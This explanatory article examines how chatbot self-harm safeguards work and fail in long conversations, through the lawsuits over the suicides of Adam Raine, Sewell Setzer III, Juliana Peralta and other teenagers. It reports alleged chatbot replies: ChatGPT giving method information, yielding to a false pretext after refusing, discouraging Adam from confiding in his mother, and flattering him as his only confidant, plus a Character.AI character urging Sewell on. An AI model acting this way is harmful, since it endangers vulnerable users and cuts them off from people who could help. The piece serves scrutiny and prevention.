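# Chatbot self-harm safeguards in long conversations and the teenage suicide cases

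## How is a chatbot supposed to respond when someone talks about suicide?

Since 2024, several families have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies, alleging that their chatbots, ChatGPT and Character.AI, responded badly when the families' teenage children talked about suicide over the weeks or months before they died. The issue drew wide public attention on 26 August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged the same day that its protections can become less reliable in long conversations. Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or find a line elsewhere through findahelpline.com.

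The families' claims concern safeguards, the parts of a chatbot product meant to prevent harmful replies or get users to help. Few people dispute that a chatbot should withhold anything that would help someone hurt themselves, acknowledge what the person feels, and point them to a person who can help. By 2025, the big chatbots mostly did this for the plainest requests. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude generally refused the highest-risk questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones whose answers could still do harm (Fortune, 2025).

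OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That comes to 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*.

### How a reply comes about

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program its developer has trained to predict the next word in a text. The model produces a reply by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and adding one, until the reply is complete.

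The model retains nothing from one reply to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and "stateless". To continue a conversation, the app sends the earlier messages again with each new one. Each user message and each chatbot reply counts as one turn, so the model receives 199 turns before its hundredth reply, 100 from the user and 99 of its own. Its earlier replies shape the next one as much as the user's messages do.

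A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, or pieces of words. One version of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, has a window of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 95,000 English words, which must hold both the incoming text and the reply. That figure is for developers who build on the model, and the window in the ChatGPT app can be smaller. When a conversation outgrows the window, the system drops the earliest messages, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit*. If a user spoke of suicide at the start, the model's input may then no longer include that disclosure.

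Memory is a separate feature, which stores facts about the user and supplies them in later chats. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024 and opened it to free users that September. At first ChatGPT saved short notes, usually because the user had asked it to remember something. On 10 April 2025 the company announced that memory would also draw on all of a subscriber's past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes this as a background process that goes through the chat history and writes up what seems useful. Adam Raine died the next day, so for nearly all the time he used ChatGPT, saved notes were the only kind of memory the company had announced.

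OpenAI wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it steers ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to. This protects privacy, but it could also mean that a new chat draws on the user's tastes and preferred tone but not on a crisis they disclosed the day before.

### The layers OpenAI described

The fullest account of ChatGPT's protections at the time is OpenAI's own *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines filed their lawsuit. It describes what the system should do but gives hardly any figures for how often the system does it.

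The innermost safeguard is the model's trained behaviour. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive, empathic language. If someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, the model should acknowledge the feelings and steer the person toward help. Developers teach this behaviour through safety training, which can make a good reply very likely but never certain, because it doesn't install a rule that a programmer could inspect. OpenAI sets out the intended behaviour in its Model Spec, a public document that it has revised several times. With GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, it introduced "safe completions", a training method that teaches the model to give a partial or general answer where a detailed one could be unsafe.

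Referral to crisis lines is the layer a user is most likely to notice. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should direct them to professional help: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, findahelpline.com elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that this logic "is built into model behavior", so the referral depends on the same training as the refusal, rather than on a separate banner triggered by certain words. Whatever weakens one can therefore weaken the other. OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that provides the hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, offers an answer that goes against its safeguards.

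A classifier is a program, separate from the chatbot's model, that scores messages or replies for a kind of content, such as self-harm, and flags those that probably contain it. OpenAI says its system automatically blocks replies that classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people using ChatGPT without logging in. It also blocks images of self-harm for everyone. Because a classifier does not share the model's training, it can in principle catch a bad reply after that training has failed. The weakness of a classifier is that the company has to choose the score at which the system blocks a reply. If that score is too low, the system cuts off novelists and people in mourning, and if it is too high, dangerous replies get through. OpenAI conceded that the system had failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because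 the classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions. OpenAI announced these reminders in August 2025, as Gizmodo reported, too late for Adam Raine. They respond to the length of a session, and OpenAI doesn't describe them as depending on what the user says. Somebody debugging code for hours would presumably get the same reminder as somebody in despair.

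The last layer was human review, which had a large gap in August 2025 that OpenAI soon began to close. When OpenAI detected a user planning to harm other people, it sent the conversation to a small trained team that could ban the account and, if the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. The post describes no such review for self-harm. OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". People may confide less if they think the police will come, and some would then confide in nobody. That is a reason not to call the police, but it doesn't explain why no trained person looked at the conversation. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI's summary from October, describes trained reviewers who assess possible signs of serious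 self-harm by teenagers and may alert parents who have linked their accounts. Later OpenAI let users name a trusted contact, who receives a brief notice, without any of the transcript, if reviewers judge the situation serious.

By then, California had passed one of the first state laws requiring chatbots that interact with minors to flag and redirect suicidal ideation, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

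### One message or the whole conversation

Suicide risk often shows in a pattern, such as a remark about sleep, a remark about a friend, and a question that looks academic by itself. OpenAI later acknowledged that signals of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. How much of the conversation each safeguard layer processes therefore matters.

The model takes in everything that fits in the context window, so its trained behaviour could in principle respond to a pattern across messages. OpenAI wrote only that its classifiers identify bad responses, without specifying how much of the preceding exchange they receive. A classifier that scores each reply in isolation will pass a long series of mild replies that are alarming when taken together. Break reminders take the whole session into account, but only its length. Human reviewers could read a full conversation, but in August 2025 that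 route was for threats to others. OpenAI wrote that it was still researching how to make the model respond appropriately when a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

Together, these safeguards give rather little protection to a teenager who talks to ChatGPT about suicide every night for months. The only safeguard that OpenAI described as both acting on self-harm and using the conversation so far was the model's own trained behaviour, which the company said "may degrade" as the exchange grows.

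Two distinct problems can produce a bad reply late in a conversation. Erosion is a rise in the chance of an unsafe reply as a conversation grows. Accumulated exposure is the growing chance of at least one unsafe reply over many replies, even if the chance per reply stays the same. If each reply independently has a probability *p* of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a hypothetical *p* of one in a thousand, that probability is about 10% after 100 replies and about 63% after 1,000. A heavy user could therefore receive a harmful answer even without erosion.

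A developer facing pure exposure has to lower the failure rate everywhere, while one facing erosion has to fix what happens late in a conversation. Single-turn tests cannot detect erosion because they judge the reply to only one message, so detecting it takes multi-turn tests, which judge replies within a longer exchange.

### Assistants and companions

ChatGPT is a general assistant that people use for tasks such as homework, coding and finding recipes. A companion chatbot plays a character, and its maker offers it as a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI is the companion product at issue in the lawsuits. The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that favours the suits, similarly describes Character.AI as marketed for entertainment and ChatGPT as marketed for general use.

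The difference affects the safeguards because a companion's role is part of the text that the model continues. Giving out a hotline number is part of an assistant's ordinary job, but a character has to step out of the story to do it. A developer selling immersive fiction has some commercial reason to keep such moments rare.

In practice, the line between assistant and companion blurs. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 as a step toward "more natural human-computer interaction", and in August 2025 it compared talking to GPT-5 to chatting with "a helpful friend". PolitiFact, which collected both statements, also cites an OpenAI report from before Adam Raine's death which warned that users might form social relationships with the chatbot and need other people less. A University of California, Davis audit of 59 language models found that expressions of intimacy toward users rose rapidly in mid-2024,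 around the time GPT-4o and some of its competitors came out. Users also drift toward treating a chatbot as a companion without anyone's encouragement. Adam Raine began with geometry and chemistry in September 2024. A year later, his father told Congress that the homework helper had gradually turned into a confidant and then, he alleged, a "suicide coach" (Fortune, 2025).

### How far to trust the court papers

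Most of what outsiders know about these conversations comes from litigation. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is one side's account. The family's lawyers choose the messages that best support their claim, and no court has yet tested the account. A judge who lets the case proceed isn't endorsing it, because at that early stage American courts generally assume the alleged facts are true and ask whether they would amount to a legal claim. In the earlier suit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), but that ruling did not determine why the boy died.

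In a November 2025 filing responding to the Raines, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats shows it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also pointed to risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT and to its terms of use, which forbid using the product for self-harm.

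These accounts contradict each other about cause but conflict much less about what ChatGPT wrote. A chatbot could refer someone to help a hundred times and also produce replies that no safeguard should have let through. Either erosion of the safeguards or accumulated exposure could produce that pattern. The figure of 100 means little without the number of messages about suicide and the dates of the referrals, which would show whether referrals became less frequent toward the end.

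The full transcripts would settle that, but OpenAI gave them to the court under seal. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company complained that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" that needed more context. In December, OpenAI added that the family wanted only a portion of the transcripts kept under seal and that it would follow the court's decision. The Washington Post reported that month that the full conversations in the cases against OpenAI were not public (quoted on an ethics blog by Currier, 2025). The newspaper charted Adam's use of ChatGPT from an analysis that the family's lawyers supplied, so even its independent reporting relied on one party's material.

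Some of this evidence is still fairly solid. Messages quoted verbatim in a complaint are probably accurate, because OpenAI holds the complete logs and could expose a misquotation. It has publicly objected to which messages were selected. OpenAI's remarks on long conversations and on its classifiers also deserve weight, because they are admissions against its own interest. Claims from either side about what caused a death deserve much less weight, as do tests that a litigant ran but did not publish. For instance, the Raines' lawyers have said that they tried several chatbots and found the problem worst with GPT-4o, and worse still in the paid version.

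More such material now exists. In early 2026 a California court coordinated some of the suits against OpenAI into a single proceeding, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 by December. One plaintiff, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count may well be exact, but a reader would need to see the other sessions to know how typical those three were.

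## What happened in Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT?

Adam Raine's parents learned of the conversations only after he died. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that the family had no idea Adam was suicidal. When they got into his phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. Mr Raine opened ChatGPT's list of past chats and read for hours, according to The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025). The most detailed public chronology is in the *First Amended Complaint* (2025) by the family's lawyers, Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, and remains one side's allegation.

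### Homework and first confidences, September to December 2024

According to the lawyers, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. Heise's *OpenAI: Suicide assistance is misuse of ChatGPT* reports more than nine months of use, which would mean he started by July. Occasional use over the summer might explain the difference. He asked about geometry, chemical formulas, the Hundred Years' War, Spanish verbs and which degrees lead to medical school, and in October about California's rules for teenage drivers. The replies quoted or described from these weeks are harmless, but the lawyers object to the way they praised his curiosity and kept offering to continue.

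That autumn a bowel condition flared up, and Adam switched to an online school programme and began staying up late, The New York Times reported. Toward the end of November he wrote to ChatGPT that he felt neither happiness nor sadness, and that his dog and his grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT explained that numbness after a loss can be protective and invited him to say more. When he wrote that he saw life as meaningless, it linked his outlook to absurdism and existential nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family. These replies were mostly sound, but according to the lawyers, none suggested a mental health professional. A teenager who reports feeling nothing after two deaths should hear that suggestion at least once.

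He first brought up suicide in December. He wrote that when his anxiety was bad it calmed him to know that suicide was possible, and that he never acted on such thoughts. The quoted reply acknowledged how hard this was to share, told him there was no shame in it, and added that many anxious people find comfort in imagining a way out. Acknowledging the feeling was right, but presenting the thought as a common comfort makes it seem ordinary, and the quoted text includes no referral to help. The quotation may be incomplete, because it opens with "First" and ends before any second point, although the lawyers mark many of their other cuts with dots.

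### From January to the first attempt

In January 2025, according to both the lawyers and The New York Times, Adam asked about specific ways of ending his life and ChatGPT supplied the information. The lawyers describe a pattern in which ChatGPT gave a detailed answer, sometimes with crisis resources, and then gave him more when he pressed further. Mr Raine repeatedly saw help-line messages as he read the conversations, particularly where his son had asked for specifics. These replies were harmful even when they included a hotline number, because Adam still had the information.

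On 10 March he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and it accurately described his thoughts as suicidal ideation. After he disclosed that he had made preparations, ChatGPT told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. This was one of the better exchanges in the *First Amended Complaint*, though the quoted part doesn't urge him to tell somebody that day. He also said more than once that he meant to act that same night. The lawyers say ChatGPT answered each of these messages by gently suggesting he reach out for help, then carried on the conversation. Those replies met the bare minimum but were far too weak for someone with a plan for that night.

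By 21 March his questions had narrowed to one method, and ChatGPT answered them in detail. When he asked something more specific, ChatGPT at first withheld the answer and gave crisis resources. Adam then gave a false reason for asking, and the next reply contained what he wanted. This is the clearest published example of a refusal breaking down. The lawyers and The New York Times report that an earlier ChatGPT reply had suggested giving such a reason.

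### The last three weeks

The lawyers allege four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. After the first, ChatGPT comforted him in words close to praise for the attempt and went on to discuss the method. When he wrote that nobody else knew, the quoted reply thanked him for his trust without asking him to tell anyone. Two days later he sent a photograph of an injury and asked whether people would notice it, and ChatGPT suggested clothing that would hide it. He then wrote that he had tried, without words, to get his mother to see the mark and that she hadn't said anything. ChatGPT's reply, harmful like the earlier ones, treated this as confirmation of his worst fears and presented the chatbot as the one who did see him.

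ChatGPT's replies on 27 March were inconsistent within a single day. After Adam's third attempt, it correctly warned him that he could still die even though he felt fine, and suggested medical attention. A few hours later he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her. Minutes after that, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and offered the chat as the place where someone would see him. In the same reply it offered to help him think through who might be safest to talk to, or to keep things between the two of them. I know of no worse reply in the complaint, because Adam was asking for someone to stop him.

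On 4 April Raine sent ChatGPT pictures of fresh self-inflicted injuries. It gave first-aid advice and suggested that he get medical attention, but when he played the injuries down it moved on to his depression. The exchanges on 6 and 7 April were plainly harmful. The lawyers allege that in them ChatGPT discussed his planned death in admiring, literary terms and agreed with his reasons for the date he had in mind.

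In the early hours of 10 April, Adam wrote that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that their grief did not oblige him to live, and offered to help him write them a letter. That night it helped him take alcohol from his parents' cabinet without waking them. Early on 11 April he sent a last photograph and asked whether what he had prepared would work. ChatGPT assessed it and, in one reply, stated outright what he intended. Adam died that day.

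The last reply also asked him to talk before doing anything final. The lawyers leave that request out of their account of the night and quote it only about fifteen pages later, in an argument about OpenAI's rules. The request doesn't redeem the rest of the reply, but someone who read only their account of the night would get a different idea of how the conversation ended.

In one of its final replies, ChatGPT mentioned a date in August that Adam had previously given for his death. That date must have been in the model's input, either from earlier in the chat or from a saved note, so the loss of earlier disclosures from the context window cannot explain what ChatGPT wrote that night.

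### Did good replies fail later, or were some poor from the start?

OpenAI's example of weakening safeguards, a hotline number first and a harmful answer many messages later, fits Adam's record only in part.

ChatGPT's refusals were already failing by January, when it was giving Raine information about suicide methods. This was weeks after he first mentioned suicide and well before his heaviest use. The family's lawyers also allege that it often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. They call OpenAI's explanation that safeguards weaken in long conversations a distraction from its decision to drop an older rule against discussing self-harm. The lawyers have a motive to argue this, because a deliberate choice is easier to blame than a technical weakness, and elsewhere in the document they use OpenAI's admission of that weakness as proof that it knew of a defect. Still, the early failures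 support their objection to OpenAI's explanation.

ChatGPT never stopped referring Raine to help. According to the lawyers, it did so when he announced his intent in March and when he made his request of 21 March, and it was still suggesting medical attention on 4 April. If all of the model's safety training had steadily eroded, the referrals should have become less frequent too. Whether they did is unknown, because neither side has published their dates.

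ChatGPT's replies changed most in how they treated the other people in Adam's life. In November, ChatGPT asked what mattered to him, and he named his family. By late March, it was steering him away from his mother. Tuquero (2025), a PolitiFact reporter who received portions of the transcripts from the family, quotes a March exchange that may show how this happened. Adam wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, and that his brother was friends only with what Adam showed him. ChatGPT repeated the thought in stronger form, describing itself as the one who had seen everything. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and it would produce darker replies as Adam's messages darkened, whether or not the safeguards had weakened.

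Besides erosion of the safeguards, two other things could explain why Adam received more unsafe replies in March than in January. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 12 February 2025, so ChatGPT may have changed between his winter and spring conversations. He was also writing far more and asking more dangerous questions, which would have brought him more unsafe replies even if the safeguards had not weakened. This probably explains a good deal of the increase.

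The chronology has another weakness as evidence of erosion, because the lawyers arranged it by date and erosion concerns the length of a conversation. Adam had many separate chats, and the complaint doesn't show whether a bad reply on 27 March was the fifth turn in a new chat or the five-hundredth in an old one. The published record therefore shows early failures well enough, but is weak evidence that longer conversations made them worse.

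### What the counts measure

The figures that newspapers repeat most come from the same document. The lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They also count 377 messages flagged for self-harm content, 181 of them scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, and report that Adam's last photograph scored 0%. Their figures show his use of ChatGPT rising steeply, but the figures are in different units and have gaps.

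| Period | Hours per day | Messages per day | Flagged messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | under 1 | not given | 2 to 3 |
| January 2025 | not given | a few dozen | not given |
| March 2025 | 3.7 on average | not given | not given |
| April 2025 | not given | more than 300 | more than 20 |

The *First Amended Complaint* calls the January and April message figures "chats", a word that in ChatGPT usually means whole conversations. Elsewhere the lawyers write that he sent over 300 messages "in a single day", which describes a peak rather than a daily habit. They also put the total, including ChatGPT's replies, at more than 650 messages a day, which fits if ChatGPT answered each of about 325 messages. In 3.7 hours, that would leave about 40 seconds for each message and its reply. Tuquero counted 384 words in a single reply, so the busiest days must have run longer than the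 average or consisted mostly of brief messages. The lawyers don't explain how they measured hours, and message times alone can't show how long someone had the app open.

The counts of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam don't prove that ChatGPT raised the subject six times as often as he did. Its replies were often much longer than his messages, and a long reply can use the word several times. Some of the 1,275 may also come from a safeguard, since referrals to the national suicide hotline may contain the word. The family's lawyers counted 74 of those referrals between December and April, according to Storyboard18, an Indian business news site citing The Washington Post. Adam's total could include mentions from ordinary reading, since he sent ChatGPT pages from *No Longer Human*, a novel by Osamu Dazai about suicide.

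It is unclear who produced the flags, and when. The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations "in real-time". The day after the family first sued, Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that OpenAI's systems had found the 377 messages. But the family had these figures when it filed the original lawsuit, and plaintiffs ordinarily get a company's internal records only after suing. The family did have Adam's account. The lawyers also attribute the photograph's score to the Moderation API, a public OpenAI service that scores any text or image a developer sends it for each kind of harmful content. They describe analysis of whole conversations in the conditional, writing of what it "would have revealed".

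Someone working for the family most likely ran Adam's messages through the public tool after his death. I haven't seen either side confirm this, and OpenAI could have had its own live scores. If so, the 377 flags show what a classifier that OpenAI gave to outside developers could detect in his messages. They don't show that OpenAI's internal systems produced 377 alerts while he was alive, or that anyone there could see one.

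The lawyers say ChatGPT's memory held notes that Adam was 16 and that he had called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". ChatGPT saves such notes during use, so these would have been written at the time of his conversations. They seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement that it steered memory away from sensitive information.

The weekly rates don't fit easily with the total of 377 flags. A steady climb from 2 or 3 flags a week to 20 over the roughly 19 weeks from the start of December to 11 April would give about 200. To reach 377 along a straight line, the rate would have had to end near 37 a week, which "more than 20" technically allows. The flags could also have bunched in late March, when the lawyers place three of the four attempts, or the total could include ChatGPT's replies while the weekly rates count only Adam's messages. Any of these would remove the conflict, but the lawyers published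 neither the weekly counts nor the rule for what they counted.

A message also did not need a high score to be flagged. Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less. The score rates a message's content, so a quotation from a novel might score as high as a confession.

The 0% score for the last photograph was the opposite failure. The lawyers cite an OpenAI figure of up to 99.8% accuracy for the tool's detection of self-harm content. A tool can have high accuracy and still miss such content. If one message in a hundred concerned self-harm, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Assuming the classifier received the photograph alone, it had no conversation to help interpret the image. The chatbot's model did have the conversation, and with it the information needed to recognise the danger. Its reply to the photograph and the messages that followed put Adam's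 intention into words.

### OpenAI's account of the same chats

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Besides its claim of more than 100 referrals, the company cited things Adam had told the chatbot. He wrote that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that people, including ones he trusted, had ignored his repeated cries for help, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had raised his dose of a medicine and that the medicine worsened his depression and made him suicidal, as Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI's lawyers argue that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

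The family's complaint already contains much of this. It quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, the same age OpenAI gives, and describes the false reason he gave on 21 March. It also describes his attempt to make his mother notice an injury and his painful talk with her three days later, which may be among the cries for help OpenAI means. His father's testimony that the family had no idea doesn't contradict this, because Adam could have believed he had signalled his distress without his family recognising it.

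The two sides' referral counts are also closer than they look. The lawyers' 74 covers messages about the crisis line, while OpenAI's figure of 100 or more covers "crisis resources and trusted individuals", so 26 or more suggestions that he talk to someone he knew would reconcile them. One hundred referrals would be roughly one for every four of the 377 flagged messages. This is a rough guide because a referral needn't have followed a flagged message, and a single reply could have needed more than a phone number. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety nonprofit, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while the conversation continues doesn't interrupt the harm.

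Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote to employees that some responses in the days before Adam's death showed areas where "our safeguards did not work as intended", The New York Times reported. It is therefore hard to argue that a fuller reading would make every quoted reply look acceptable. But the company's complaint about selective quotation is partly fair. The lawyers quoted 39 words of the 384-word reply about Adam's brother, and the December quotation may end before a referral.

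OpenAI and the family disagree about who is responsible for the false reason Adam gave. OpenAI says he used it to get around the safeguards. The family says ChatGPT offered him the idea and had months of evidence about why he was really asking. If the chats confirm this, it would have been sensible for ChatGPT to treat the new reason with suspicion on 21 March. The two sides disagree even more sharply about what caused his death. Jonathan Singer, a suicide-prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told The New York Times that people have many reasons for thinking of ending their lives and that "it's rarely one thing".

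Complete transcripts would show where in each chat the harmful replies came, whether referrals became rarer as a chat got longer, and what the lawyers cut. They would also show when a false reason was first suggested and how often Adam used one. They could show how many of the more than 100 referrals came in the same reply as harmful information, which would change how much that figure, the most favorable to OpenAI, helps its defense. The court would also need OpenAI's internal logs to see what the company's live classifiers recorded between September and April.

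## Do the other teenage cases show the same pattern?

The other teenage cases only partly match Adam Raine's. The families of Sewell Setzer III and Juliana Peralta sued over Character.AI, and the families of Amaurie Lacey and Mathias Habib sued over ChatGPT. None of the four cases clearly shows a chatbot that responded well to talk of suicide at first and worse as the conversation grew. Character.AI's answers were allegedly inadequate from the beginning, and the families' public accounts of the ChatGPT cases don't include enough about the early replies to tell. The cases resemble Raine's more closely in that the chatbot allegedly became a confidant, and nobody who could have stepped in learned how serious things were.

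### Sewell Setzer III, 14, Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, from Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and had his last conversation there on 28 February 2024, according to Yang, in *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen’s suicide*. He died immediately afterwards, a little over ten months after he started using the app. He was attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says in her complaint that he became withdrawn within four or five months, slept badly and found ways around his parents' screen-time limits, as ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports. His parents found him a therapist. But Garcia learned of his relationship with the character only after he died, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user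 suicides*.

ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* recounts the complaint, which alleges that Sewell talked openly to the character about his suicidal thoughts. TechSpot describes one alleged exchange in which the character asked whether he had a plan. He said he did but had doubts, and the character replied that his doubts were no reason to hold back. It was reasonable to ask about a plan. Crisis counsellors also ask, because having a plan raises the risk, but they do so in order to act on the answer.

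Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents Sewell's family, alleges that the character repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide. If that is accurate, the chatbot not only missed a warning but also returned to the subject when Sewell had not raised it.

Central Florida Public Media (2024) reports that the complaint also includes a screenshot of the last exchange. Sewell told the character that he was coming home to her right away, and the family's lawyers say that the character had urged him to. Those words don't mention suicide, so a safeguard that checked single messages for dangerous phrases would have missed them. They are alarming only alongside what he had written earlier.

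Character.AI had few safeguards that could have failed. The company rated the app unsuitable for children under 13, or under 16 in the European Union, but did not verify anyone's age. The model may have had some training in how to respond to talk of self-harm, but the app had no fixed crisis message. A spokesperson confirmed for The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) that the company first added a pop-up directing users to the 988 lifeline around October 2024. This was about two years after the app's launch, and the company announced it a day after Garcia sued. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had shown similar messages for years.

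In court, Character.AI expressed sympathy and argued that the First Amendment covered its chatbot's output. Its lawyers cited a case in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's death and lost, according to WORLD's *Tragic case asks whether First Amendment covers AI*. This defence did not depend on what the character had written, because it concerned whether the company could be liable for speech at all. The judge rejected the free-speech argument at an early stage, as Bloomberg Law reported, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

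### Juliana Peralta, 13, Character.AI

Juliana Peralta, from Thornton, Colorado, downloaded Character.AI in August 2023. She died less than three months later, on 8 November, according to CBS News. Her death came more than three months before Sewell's, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. They did not know until that year that she had talked to a chatbot about suicide.

Her case is the best documented of the four. Reporters at The Washington Post read 300 pages of her conversations with a character called Hero, from the video game *Omori*, and the programme *60 Minutes* read a similar number, according to CBS News. So the public account doesn't rest only on the lawyers' quotations.

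Some of Hero's advice was sound. When Juliana wrote that her friends were leaving her out, it replied sympathetically, suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and encouraged her to keep a therapy appointment her mother had made. But its tone stayed optimistic as her messages became darker. When she stated her intent outright, Hero begged her to stop and promised that they would work through it together. A friend her age might have written much the same, but could also have told a teacher or her mother.

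The lawsuit alleges that Juliana told the app almost daily that she was thinking of harming herself, and that it never pointed her to resources, alerted anybody or ended the chat. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) reports the broader allegation that the bot offered no resources or help, but "no help" is too strong, given what the Post's reporters read. The lack of a crisis response was still a grave failure, because her appointment was about a week away when she died. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told the newspaper that Juliana "didn't need a pep talk" and should have gone to hospital at once.

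Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that chatbots seem to put their special relationship with a person ahead of that person staying alive. Hero's promise fits that description, since Hero asked Juliana to keep working on the problem with it. ChatGPT similarly presented its chat with Adam Raine as the place where someone would see him.

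As precautions, the Peraltas charged their devices in the hallway at night, and Montoya occasionally checked the apps on her daughter's phone. But Apple's App Store rated Character.AI 12+ at the time, so Juliana could install it without approval, and Montoya associated the name with Disney characters and anime.

Before the parents sued, Character.AI said it could not comment on potential litigation and had invested substantial resources in safety. Its spokesperson also said that users create almost all of the app's characters. The parents allege in their lawsuits that the company's technology largely determines how those characters behave. Who created a character matters less for a crisis response, because the company could have shown the same pop-up with every character, as it did eleven months after Juliana's death.

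### Amaurie Lacey, 17, ChatGPT

Amaurie Lacey died on 2 June 2025, about seven weeks after Adam Raine. Amaurie's father, Cedric Lacey, brought one of seven lawsuits filed in California courts on 6 November. Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, that the other six lawsuits concerned adults.

Amaurie used GPT-4o, the same model as Adam. The lawsuit says that he turned to ChatGPT for help and that it instead caused addiction and depression and "eventually" advised him on a method. The lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, describes "weeks" of growing dependence in which he withdrew from other people and activities, and then explicit instructions. The summary gives no start date or message count.

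Neither account describes how ChatGPT answered when Amaurie first mentioned suicide, so it is unclear whether its safeguards weakened over time. The word "eventually" suggests they did, but ChatGPT might have given the same answer in the first week if he had asked then. A harmful reply after weeks of conversation shows that safeguards weakened only if ChatGPT had responded better to the same kind of request earlier.

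Amaurie had the same safeguards as Adam, since break reminders and parental controls came later. If he paid for ChatGPT, it could also draw on all his past chats, a feature Adam could have had for a day at most. The lawyers say GPT-4o's designers made it track past conversations, but they don't say in their summary whether anything Amaurie disclosed in one chat affected the replies in another.

OpenAI called the seven cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reprints a fuller statement, in which OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people toward real-world support. The statement describes how ChatGPT is meant to behave and doesn't address the responses Amaurie received.

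### Mathias Habib, 15, ChatGPT

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese schoolboy, died on 22 April 2026. His parents sued OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). He had used ChatGPT for nearly three years, so he must have started at 12 or 13. For most of that time he asked it now and then about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars, his family told the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI (*Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

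The family dates the change to January 2026, when Mathias decided to read the *Meditations* of the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. He first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months ChatGPT led him on to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism. The family's longer statement, which LBCI published in Arabic, says that ChatGPT had his age on record and that the logs show it describing suicide approvingly.

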